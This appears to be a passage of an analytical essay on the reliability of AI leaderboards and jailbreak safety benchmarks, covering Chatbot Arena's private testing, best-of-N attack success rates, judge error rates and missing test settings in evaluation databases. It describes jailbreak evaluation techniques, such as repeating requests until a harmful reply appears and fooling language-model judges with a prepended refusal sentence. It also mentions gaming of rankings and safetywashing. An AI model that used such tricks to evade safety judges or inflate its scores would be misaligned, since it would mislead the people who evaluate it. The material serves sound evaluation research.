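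Contexts' *Rating the Rankings* points out that one school can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so schools spend heavily on improving their numbers whether or not this improves teaching. Better rules don't necessarily end the problem. An article reposted by GSRA (2016) describes how U.S. News and the American Bar Association tightened the rules on reporting graduates' jobs, so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work at a law firm. Sauder called it "a continual game", in which people find ways around each improved measure.

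This research shows how the pressure works, but not how strong it would be elsewhere. A law school can't leave the U.S. News ranking, but an academic who studies AI safety can choose another benchmark, or a topic that has none, and no aggregator site has comparable authority over the field. Companies that sell AI models are more like the law schools, because others will test and rank their products whether or not they agree to it.

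### The Leaderboard Illusion

AI companies adapted their behaviour to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard created in 2023. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. Because users keep writing new prompts, a developer can't simply train its model to memorise the test.

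*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the operators let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each receive a score with a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that submits one model gets no such advantage. In practice the versions differ, so private testing also helps a company find its best model, but the published score will still tend to be too high.

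Contests also produce data that companies can use for training. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights received a combined 29.7%. In an experiment, the team varied the share of Arena data used to train a model. Raising it from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with prompts resembling the Arena's, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows that training on the data would help a company, but it doesn't show that any company climbed the table that way.

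The operators had also quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. The statistical method behind the scores relies on a well-connected set of contests, so if old models disappear while users' prompts change, the remaining scores become harder to compare. Of the models retired without notice, 64% had open weights or were fully open source.

The operators' position has some merit. In December 2024 they published a policy committing them to sample models at a consistent rate, though the paper reports that disparities continued. Private testing lets developers try a model before release and gives the public an early look at it. A company that enters more models will also collect more votes, even without favouritism. Singh, Nan and colleagues accept that private testing can be justified and that running the Arena takes a lot of work. They object mainly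 to letting companies hide scores, and think the problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large providers.

The team had a stake in the matter too. Several members work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena with open-weight models and had complained to the operators that one of them was rarely shown to users. Cohere also tested private versions there as part of the study. But the central objection doesn't depend on trusting Cohere, because anyone can work out that the best of 27 noisy scores will tend to be too high.

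### Which objections apply to safety tables

Like earlier leaderboards, safety scores can leave out qualities that matter. A defence can lead a table of attack success rates while doubling the cost of every reply. Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks, especially on dashboards. Another reasonable selection of datasets could put a different model first on the LibrAI Leaderboard. Broad names are just as much of a problem. A model could top Wizwand's "Safety Alignment" table by refusing every HarmBench request and still deceive its users about other things.

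Selective reporting may be easier with safety benchmarks than on Chatbot Arena. A developer can download a public set of harmful requests, test many versions of a model and publish the best result, all without any site's permission. People who run an aggregator that copies the score have no way of knowing how many versions the developer tested.

The evidence about crowding and monoculture applies less well to safety research. It comes from fields with many papers and, in Koch and Peterson's case, decades of history. Most jailbreak benchmarks are only a few years old, and a young field may gain more than it loses by settling on a few shared tests. Evidence from safety research itself is needed to determine whether top scores draw researchers away from harder safety problems or encourage safetywashing (presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety).

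Safety scores also have problems that the older critiques barely touch.

Attackers change their methods when a defence blocks them, so a low attack success rate describes only the attacks that someone has tried. RobustBench's flagged model, for example, lost most of its claimed robustness under better attacks. An accuracy score on an ordinary image classification test remains true of the test pictures, because they do not change in response to the classifier.

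A table that ranks defences can reward obscurity. Researchers try to break well-known defences, and each success worsens the defence's score, while a defence that nobody attacks keeps the score from its original paper. The neglected defence may therefore rank higher because it has faced weaker attacks. A table that ranks attacks also shows people with bad intentions which ones have worked.

When a language model judges the replies, the score depends on the judge's behaviour as well as that of the model being tested. A defence that changes the style of a reply could therefore affect the verdict without making the content any safer. Koch and Peterson raise a similar concern about leaderboards like Chatbot Arena, where the benchmark itself becomes a black box because nobody knows what voters value or how expert they are.

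Careful people may disagree about what counts as harm, and more careful labelling of safety benchmarks won't settle those disagreements. They may disagree, for example, on whether a model should explain to a novelist how a poison works, or give dosage advice to someone who is going to take an illegal drug anyway. Ordinary benchmarks also contain wrong labels. Dehghani and colleagues cite research that found errors in 6% of ImageNet's validation examples, and correcting such errors can change the order of closely matched models. But careful people will usually agree on whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. A dashboard that averages several safety benchmarks combines scores that depend on each benchmark's own definition of harm.

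A bug in an accuracy test usually lowers the score, so researchers have a reason to look for it. But in tests of a defence where a lower score is better, many bugs make the defence look more effective.

| Fault in the test | Effect on attack success rate | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The attack code has a bug | Too low | Authors of a defence |
| The model returns empty or truncated replies | Too low | Authors of a defence |
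| The judge misses harmful replies | Too low | Authors of a defence |
| The judge flags harmless replies | Too high | Authors of an attack |

Several leading scores in Wizwand's tables are 0, which is the best possible score but also the one a broken test is most likely to produce. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether the defence was strong or the attack never worked properly.

Low attack success rates are also hard to rank. If one defence lets through 2 of 100 harmful requests and another lets through 4, the test can't show which is better, even though the first rate is half the second. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.2% to 7% for the first defence and from about 1% to 10% for the second.

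## Whether safety scores can be compared without their test conditions

Sending more requests would eventually show which of those two defences lets less through. It wouldn't help if one team counted an attack as successful when any of ten tries worked while the other allowed only one try, or if the judge made more mistakes on one defence's replies than on the other's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared.

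### Two requirements

The Microsoft team begins with a drug trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new drug are alive, compared with 40% of those on the standard treatment. These figures accurately describe the patients in the trial. But a doctor who concludes that the drug is better is making a prediction about other patients, and the difference between the two numbers isn't enough to support it.

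The two numbers must first be of the same kind. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would not show which drug was better, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement conceptual coherence. Their second requirement, measurement validity, is that each number must be a sound measurement of what it stands for. Doctors can easily tell whether a patient is alive, but deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement, and in most jailbreak tests a program makes that judgement.

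In these terms, an attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack achieves its goal on a request from some wider population of harmful requests. That probability depends on what counts as harm, which requests belong to the population, what the attacker can do and how many tries the attacker gets. If two studies differ on these points, they are estimating different probabilities, and the attack with the higher estimate may not be the stronger one. In the team's view, a comparison that meets both requirements is meaningful, but many published comparisons fail at least one.

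The argument applies only to comparisons. A tester who gets one dangerous reply from a model has shown that the model can produce one, whatever the success rate.

### One try against 392

The team's main example comes from Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), who compared their attack, Generation Exploitation, with an established attack, GCG. On the chat version of Llama 2 13B, they reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

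For GCG, they generated one reply to each request. For their own attack, they generated 392, eight at each of 49 sampling settings. They then used a scoring model to select the reply most likely to count as harmful, and ran the judge on only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own runs that judging every reply would have changed the result only modestly. The 0.89 is therefore in effect a best-of-392 rate, compared with a one-try rate of 0.31 for GCG.

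The formula for a best-of-K rate shows how far apart the two can be. Let p be the chance that one reply to a given request counts as harmful, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. If the replies are independent, the chance that none of K replies counts is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. At least one success happens in all other cases:

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

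With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98, so a request that fails 99 times out of 100 will almost certainly count as a success. If all the requests were equally hard, a p of about 0.0056, or one harmful reply in roughly 180, would be enough to produce the published 0.89.

None of this shows that GCG is the better attack. Its success rate might also have risen a great deal with 392 tries, but nobody can work out how much from the published figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful on a request if any of 392 prompts, taken from the 500 it generated along the way, had worked.

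They also tested whether the sampling settings had made the models easier to attack, as Huang and colleagues believed. They reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 with the same 100 requests, this time collecting 49 replies at every setting. The one-try rate stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting and rose only at the most random. The best-of-49 rate climbed steadily as the replies became more random, so most of the models' apparent weakness came from repeating each request.

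Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 elaborate attacks on eight models, giving each attack about 50 tries per request. As a baseline, they sent the unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests that Chu's team had published and sent each one unaltered 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, with the randomness set very high. The success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 0.88 on this model, and most had stayed below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not directly comparable, but there is little reason to include an attack in a table if it does worse than repeating the unaltered request.

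Very random replies are often nonsense, and a judge may mistake some of it for harm. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered requests to the same Llama 2 model at an ordinary default level of randomness. With one reply per request, the success rate was 0% according to all three of their judges. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% according to a search for stock refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model. One author read the replies and estimated about 42%, using a standard the paper calls subjective. Many of the successes were therefore false, but a model that had looked perfectly safe with one reply per request still gave harmful answers to roughly half of the requests when sampled 100 times. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may hold up better.

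### Requests of unequal difficulty

The formula above describes a single request. A score averages over many requests, and p is different for each.

Suppose two models both have a one-try rate of 20% on 100 requests. The first always answers the same 20 requests and never answers the other 80, while the second has a 20% chance of answering any request on each independent try. After ten tries per request, the first model's rate is still 20%, but the second's is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A reader who knew only the one-try rate could not tell the models apart. If tries are independent and the average one-try rate is p, the ten-try rate can be at most 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

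*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that these differences change rankings in practice. It tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with requests from HarmBench. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on one try, but Augmentation had overtaken it by 15 tries. Neither order is wrong, because the one-try rate matters more for casual misuse and the rate after many tries matters more for attackers who automate their requests.

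An aggregator site might hope to get round the problem by converting all its scores to the same number of tries. Feng and colleagues show what that would take. They describe the spread of p across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Once the number of tries is large, the share of requests that still haven't succeeded shrinks in a regular way. If rₙ is the success rate after n tries, then after a larger number N:

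1 − r_N ≈ (1 − rₙ) × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α depends on how many requests have a very small p, the chance that a single try succeeds. Using 100 tries per request, the team predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method.

The score doesn't include α. If two attacks both reach 50% after 100 tries, but α is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other, the formula gives about 60% and 84% after 1,000 tries. Estimating α requires knowing how often each individual request succeeded, so a site that has only the 50% score can't convert it to a score for 1,000 tries.

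### Requests that aren't harmful

Using the same number of tries removes one difference between tests. Whether the scores measure safety still depends first on the requests used.

Chu's 160 requests were supposed to cover 16 kinds of behaviour that AI companies' policies forbid. With one try and no attack, success rates ranged from 0.31 on the Llama model to 0.52 on Vicuna 7B, and they exceeded 0.8 in a few categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to find out why. The adult content category included a request for tips on using dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. They also judged ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly wouldn't in two, and was borderline in seven.

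Chu's team concluded that attacks got past OpenAI's ban on political activities more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For most of those requests, it isn't clear that answering was wrong, so a more helpful model would look less safe on such a test.

### What a judge's mistakes do to a score

Suppose now that the requests are sound and the number of tries is the same. The judge can still distort the comparison, and simple algebra shows how. Let a be the true share of replies that are harmful. The judge catches a share of these equal to its recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly flags some of the harmless replies, and that share is its false positive rate (FPR). The harmful replies therefore add TPR × a to the score and the harmless ones add FPR × (1 − a):

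expected score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the expected score is simply a.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to compare two models that are equally safe, with half of each model's replies harmful. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the first model's expected score is 0.46 and the second's is 0.60. The error rates that fit this description are a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second:

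first model: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

second model: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The judge's errors on the first model's replies are mostly missed harm, while its errors on the second's are mostly false alarms. Its overall accuracy is the same for both, so readers of a paper that reported only accuracy would not know about this difference.

Something like this happens with real models. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) noticed that both of their judges often misclassified a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In the same paper, one attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reversed the two models' ranking.

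The length of a reply may also affect a safety score. The HarmBench team found that success rates fell when they let target models write longer replies. More text at the end of a harmful reply doesn't normally make it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length.

### How often judges are wrong

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured the error rates of four judges on 596 replies that the HarmBench team had used to check its classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed little but raised a fair number of false alarms. The other three judges were small general-purpose language models given short instructions. Their precision was between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from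 0.06 to 0.65.

Gao doesn't report false positive rates, but the counts in the paper imply them, because about 270 of the replies were harmful and 326 were not. With those rates, the formula gives each judge's expected score for a given true rate.

| Judge | TPR (recall) | FPR | Score if the true rate is 40% | Score if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.16 | 49% | 20% |
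| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.13 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.01 | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.01 | 3% | 1% |

Multiplying the true 40% by the recall and dividing by the precision gives another estimate of the classifier's score, 47%. That assumes the precision would stay at 0.835, but precision falls as harmful replies become rarer, because false alarms then make up more of what the judge flags. Gao's suggested correction, multiplying a reported score by the judge's precision, has the same problem. It works well for a true rate of 40%, turning 49% into 41%. But a good defence should produce low true rates, and for a true rate of 5% the correction turns 20% into 17%, still more than three times too high.

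Gao also tested how easily the judges could be misled. Adding one sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply reversed between 39% and 88% of the language models' correct verdicts, but less than 1% of the classifier's. A defence that trained a model to apologise before complying could therefore score very well with the language-model judges and gain almost nothing with the classifier.

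The low recall figures probably overstate the problem with language models as judges. Gao used free models with at most a few billion parameters and didn't tune their instructions. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran five published judging methods on a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, and compared them with the HarmBench classifier on two sets of replies labelled by people. On the first set, of 400 replies, the JADES method agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, the StrongREJECT method 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES also came first on the second set, with 95.2%.

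The JADES team built the first of these sets, which might have favoured JADES, but a different team built the second. Accuracy also overstates how well judges perform on the second set, where calling every reply harmless would score 78%. JailbreakBench's judging method was 85.5% accurate on that set, but more than a third of the replies it flagged as harmful were harmless.

### "A Coin Flip for Safety"

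By far the largest check on judges is less reassuring. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models. They sent the models 100 HarmBench requests, both unaltered and with four attacks. Team members labelled 2,370 of the replies and paid workers labelled the rest, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 and above counted as harmful.

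For the main comparison, the team kept 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so that guessing would score 50%. Four judges did little better. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of the replies that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unaltered requests, and 58% of those from a larger model, Gemma 27B. Changing the judges' score thresholds didn't help either. Given one harmful and one harmless reply from the Llama model, a judge called JailJudge scored the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

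The study's main limitation is how the team chose the replies. People labelled only those that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Most replies in a jailbreak test are plain refusals, and paying people to confirm them would have used up the budget. But this left out the replies that are easiest to judge, and one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the set. The results therefore show how judges perform on disputed replies, not that half of all verdicts in a normal test are wrong.

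*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight judges against human labels for a complete set of 1,040 replies from two Llama models under the GCG attack. All eight judges classified 918 of the replies as failed attacks and 10 as successful. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that people considered harmful. So although the judges all agreed on about nine replies in ten, the success rates they reported ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with a rate of about 4.6% based on the human labels.

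In that study, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones, giving it a recall of 0.56 and a false positive rate below 1%. On Gao's replies, its recall was 0.974 and its false positive rate was 16%. The classifier flagged too many of Gao's replies and too few in this study because the replies were different. A judge's error rates on one test therefore can't be used to correct scores from other tests.

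The judge's errors also build up when an attack gets many tries. Nguyen and colleagues apply the formula for repeated tries to these errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 replies is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. An attack that never produced anything harmful would therefore get a success rate of nearly 40%.

Schwinn and colleagues found signs of this with an attack called Best-of-N, which can use up to 10,000 tries per request. In one of their comparisons, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack. The overall size of the correction is less certain because the paper's percentages for harmful and harmless replies don't match its counts. The team could also correct rates only downwards for false alarms, not upwards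 for missed harm, because nobody labelled the replies that the judge, StrongREJECT, had passed as safe.

### Where the threshold sits

Moving the threshold for a successful attack changes the success rate most when the judge often gives grades in the middle of its scale. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, one judge graded replies from 1 to 5. Counting grades of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top grade, as some published papers do, gave 1.3%. A second judge used a scale from 0 to 10, and its success rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% wherever the team set the threshold, because nearly all its grades were close to 0 or 10.

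A threshold can also be a number of verdicts. Language models used as judges may rule differently on the same reply if their temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is above zero. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, therefore propose to count a success only if the judge returns the same harmful verdict k times in a row. The choice of rule has an enormous effect on borderline replies. For a reply that the judge flags 80% of the time, with independent verdicts, the possibilities are:

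| Rule | Formula | Chance that the reply counts |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful verdict out of one | p | 80% |
| At least one out of ten | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ | more than 99.9% |
| Ten out of ten | p¹⁰ | 11% |

The three researchers, from the chip company Qualcomm, tried four attacks on five open models, with two versions of Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one to count an attack as successful lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. The rate for the PAIR attack, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The judge's temperature had a larger effect. With ten verdicts required, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered success rates by 15 to 54 points, and the rate for the Crescendo attack fell from 86% to 32%. At a temperature of 0, the judge gave the same verdict every time, so the number of verdicts required made no difference.

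Monteuuis and colleagues say that a single verdict inflates success rates. That is true if the rate is meant to measure how reliably an attack works, but an attacker may need only one harmful reply. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row also introduces errors. If the judge recognises a harmful reply 90% of the time, that reply has only a 35% chance of being counted as harmful. Rates based on one verdict and on ten measure different things, so this is again a problem of conceptual coherence. The size of the shifts is also uncertain. The target models were small or lightly protected, and at least one of the comparisons used only ten requests, so a single changed verdict moved the rate by ten points.

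Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always make a model give the same answer every time, at least when the model runs on a company's service. The same team sent 20 harmless questions ten times each to two of Anthropic's models at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. If a judge model runs on such a service, its verdicts may vary even when a paper reports every setting.

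*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which attack success rates varied with the target model's system prompt, chat template and size. The target's temperature seems to matter less. In the Qualcomm tests, it changed rates by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction.

### When rankings survive

Hardt's argument for benchmarks was that rankings can be sound when scores aren't. The judge formula shows when that should hold for safety tests. If the judge makes the same kinds of error on two models, whose true rates are a₁ and a₂, subtracting one expected score from the other gives:

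difference in scores = (TPR − FPR) × (a₁ − a₂)

As long as the judge is more likely to flag a harmful reply than a harmless one, the models stay in the right order, but the judge's errors shrink the gap between their scores. With the error rates from Gao's study, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 16 points with the HarmBench classifier but only about 1 point with the weakest judge, and chance variation could easily hide a difference that small.

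Several studies found this kind of stability. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) judged the same replies from six models 12 times, wording the judge's instructions differently each time. The average rank correlation between the resulting tables was 0.89. The safest and least safe models almost never moved. The changes came in the middle of the table, where GLM and Sonnet swapped places in 84% of statistical resamples. The scores were less steady than the ranks. For requests involving copyright, the share of replies judged harmful varied by almost 40 points when only the wording of the judge's instructions changed.

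Strong judges with detailed criteria may agree even more closely. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand and respond to physical risks, such as those a robot might face, used three recent models from different companies to mark the same answers from five target models. Changing the judge moved no score by more than 1.5 points, and the only models that swapped ranks had been within 1.9 points of one another. However, these judges had reference answers, which makes marking easier than deciding without them whether a reply is harmful.

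In the Qualcomm tests, too, the attacks ranked in the same order whether the team required one verdict or ten. So we can place some trust in a ranking from one study, with one judge and one set of conditions, when the gaps between scores are wide.

A comparison of safety scores can still fail if the judge's error rates differ between models. With the two sets of error rates in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the first model could give harmful replies 23 percentage points more often than the second and still get the same score. They point out that standardising the test doesn't prevent this, since the judge in their example is the same for both models.

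Attack scores are especially sensitive to test conditions because attacks produce such different kinds of reply. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests. An attack based on low-resource languages had the highest average success rate, 96.0%, when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. It had the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. In 31 of the 50 final replies the team examined from one target model, the model had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

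The number of tries can also reverse a ranking within one study. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first recorded 64% for an attack called Rewriting, which had up to 25 tries, and 32% for DeepInception, which had one. When they allowed both at most five, DeepInception reached 66% and Rewriting fell to 16%. They had also changed how Rewriting searched, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal. Equal tries also don't mean equal effort, because some attacks use far more computing per try. The team didn't repeat its experiments, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

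Rankings from different benchmarks are even harder to reconcile. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 models through four tests of AI agents and measured how well the four rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The result was 0.10, no better than expected from random rankings. Grok 4.20 ranked as the least safe of the 12 on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Each test had only about 50 items per model, so some of the disagreement is noise. But a model can also do well on one test and badly on another because they measure different behavior. AgentDojo measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, while ODCV-Bench measures whether it misbehaves in pursuit of a goal.

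Even a very large gap between scores in a table compiled from many papers isn't enough on its own to settle a comparison. The low-resource language attack's score changed by 93 points with the same attack, requests and target models.

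## How much of the test conditions is lost on the way to a site or a citation

Readers could allow for many of these problems if every row in a table named its judge, threshold, target model and number of tries. Most rows don't, but for years it was hard to say how many because each site stored its results differently. In 2026, a public database called Every Eval Ever converted results from many sites into a common format, so anyone can now count the missing details.

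### What Every Eval Ever collects

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched the database in February 2026. Contributors write converters that turn the output of testing software, or an existing leaderboard, into standard records. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 230,000 test runs on 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 source formats. About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and another 12% from Hugging Face, so the database mostly collects results from other aggregators.

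Each record describes one run of one model. It lists the organisation that supplied the result and whether the model's developer ran the test. It also identifies the model, the service or software that ran it, and settings such as temperature and maximum answer length. Each score has a flag for whether lower is better. An optional second file holds the individual prompts and replies.

The project accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude many existing results. Contributors leave an unknown setting blank or mark it as unknown rather than assume a default. If two sources disagree about the same model, the database keeps both results. Under the project's rules, maintainers correct an error by adding a new record that points to the old one.

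### Mostly blank

Batzner and colleagues worked out how often each of the 31 formats supplies certain details, then averaged the results.

| Field | Average share of rows with an entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |
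| Number of parameters in the model | 3% |

The record's uncertainty estimate includes the number of samples, which is the number of test items the score is based on, not the number of attempts at each item.

The figure for the platform depends heavily on how one takes the average. If rᵢ is the share of rows in format i that name a platform, there are two ways to do it:

macro-average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₃₁) ÷ 31

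micro-average = rows that name a platform ÷ all rows

The macro-average gives every format equal weight, and the micro-average gives every row equal weight. If one site has 100 rows and always names the platform, while another has 9,900 rows and never does, the macro-average is 50% and the micro-average is 1%. In the real database, the macro-average is 27%. Batzner and colleagues find the platform missing or unknown in 98% of all rows, which would make the micro-average 2%, but their own breakdown lists 2,383 named platforms in about 229,600 rows, which is closer to 1%. The 27% describes a typical source, but a reader who picks a row at random has only a 1% to 2% chance of finding the platform named.

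Neither figure measures only lost information. Under the project's guide, contributors name a platform only for models they reached through a company's online service. For models run on their own computers, they name the software instead, so a blank platform field is sometimes correct. A missing temperature is a better sign of lost information, because temperature matters whenever a model writes its own answers.

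Even the model name, the field that is always filled in, can be misleading. The list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 runs) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604 runs), and it also includes "Human" (545 runs). The most common entry, GPT-4o, has 4,443 runs, but OpenAI released several versions under that name, and they may not refuse the same requests.

### One name, two numbers

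A benchmark score can depend on the harness, the software that puts the questions to a model and marks the answers. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, a Meta model from 2023, which scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with Stanford's HELM and 48.8 with lm-eval-harness. In a table that lists only the model, the benchmark and the score, the two results look contradictory. A test that also needs a judge leaves even more room for disagreement than MMLU, which has an answer key.

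Sometimes the name of the metric hides the difference. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better:

perplexity = e^(total prediction error ÷ number of units)

Some scripts calculate perplexity per token, the word fragments that models process, and others calculate it per word. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Papers can report either number as "perplexity", much as they can report either a one-try rate or a best-of-392 rate as "attack success rate".

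Good records don't guarantee that rerunning a test will give the same result. The team reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results item by item with Stanford's published records. On one benchmark, the official replies from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, whereas the team's run produced text and a low score. In a jailbreak test, empty replies would have been scored as perfectly safe. On another benchmark, the two runs had selected different test items despite using the same recipe. The team could find these faults only because HELM had published individual replies.

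### Who left the fields blank

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used Every Eval Ever to examine about 102,000 results in June 2026. The two projects share data and several members, so this is not an independent check. However, the team merged different names for the same model and looked more closely at who had reported each result. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature was missing from 93.9%.

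Developers gave the least detail. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside group had published results. The outside groups' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in on average, and the developers' records had none.

A reader can rarely check one source against another, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and the non-profit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different ones.

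In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Leshem Choshen, one of the leaders of Every Eval Ever, said he expected such conflicts: "Once you have everything in one place, the discrepancies will come to light." This is a fair point in favour of aggregator sites, since nobody would notice the conflict over Llama 3.2 by reading either source alone.

It is harder to tell whether the missing details were never published or were lost by the site. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record and say that any site using the same sources would have them. That is surely true of a leaderboard that never published its settings. But a paper may state the temperature in an appendix that a converter doesn't read, and the resulting record looks exactly like one from a paper that never mentioned it. A count of blank fields therefore measures how much is missing for the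 reader but can't separate the two causes.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that filling the gaps by rerunning everything in the database would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with a more expensive one, not counting the extra cost of agent tests or human labelling.

### A place for the judge, but not for the threshold

The new format has much more room for a safety score's test conditions than the old Papers with Code record. When a language model acts as judge, a contributor can enter its name, temperature and exact instructions. If there are several judges, the contributor can also enter whether the result is a majority vote or an average.

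The threshold has no field of its own. A contributor can put it among the metric's parameters or in a space for additional details, where other people's software may not read it. The maximum number of attempts has a field, but it is in the settings for agents. The judge field is designed for a model, so human raters don't fit there.

A field is also useful only if it is filled in. Batzner and colleagues describe three main converters, but mention copying the judge's name and instructions only for Inspect AI, a testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute. They mention no such step for the HELM converter, although HELM Safety depends on a judge.

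People who work with the format have found other gaps. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists 79 open comments. One contributor points out that the format doesn't mark when a score is an average over several benchmarks, so software can't reliably identify these averages. Anyone importing a safety dashboard would have this problem with its overall index.

The database provides little evidence about jailbreaks, since none of its 25 most common benchmarks is a jailbreak test. Safety appears mainly as one part of RewardBench and its successor, which have about 2,400 runs between them. These benchmarks test reward models, which grade answers while developers train another model. The safety part checks whether the reward model prefers the better response to a risky request. The benchmarks specify the better response in advance, so the score does not depend on a separate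 judge. The low fill rates therefore come mostly from tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and the rates for jailbreak results could be higher or lower.

The one figure Reuel and colleagues give for safety benchmarks is encouraging. Only 0.8% of the results on these benchmarks came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks that test agents.

### What gets copied out of a paper

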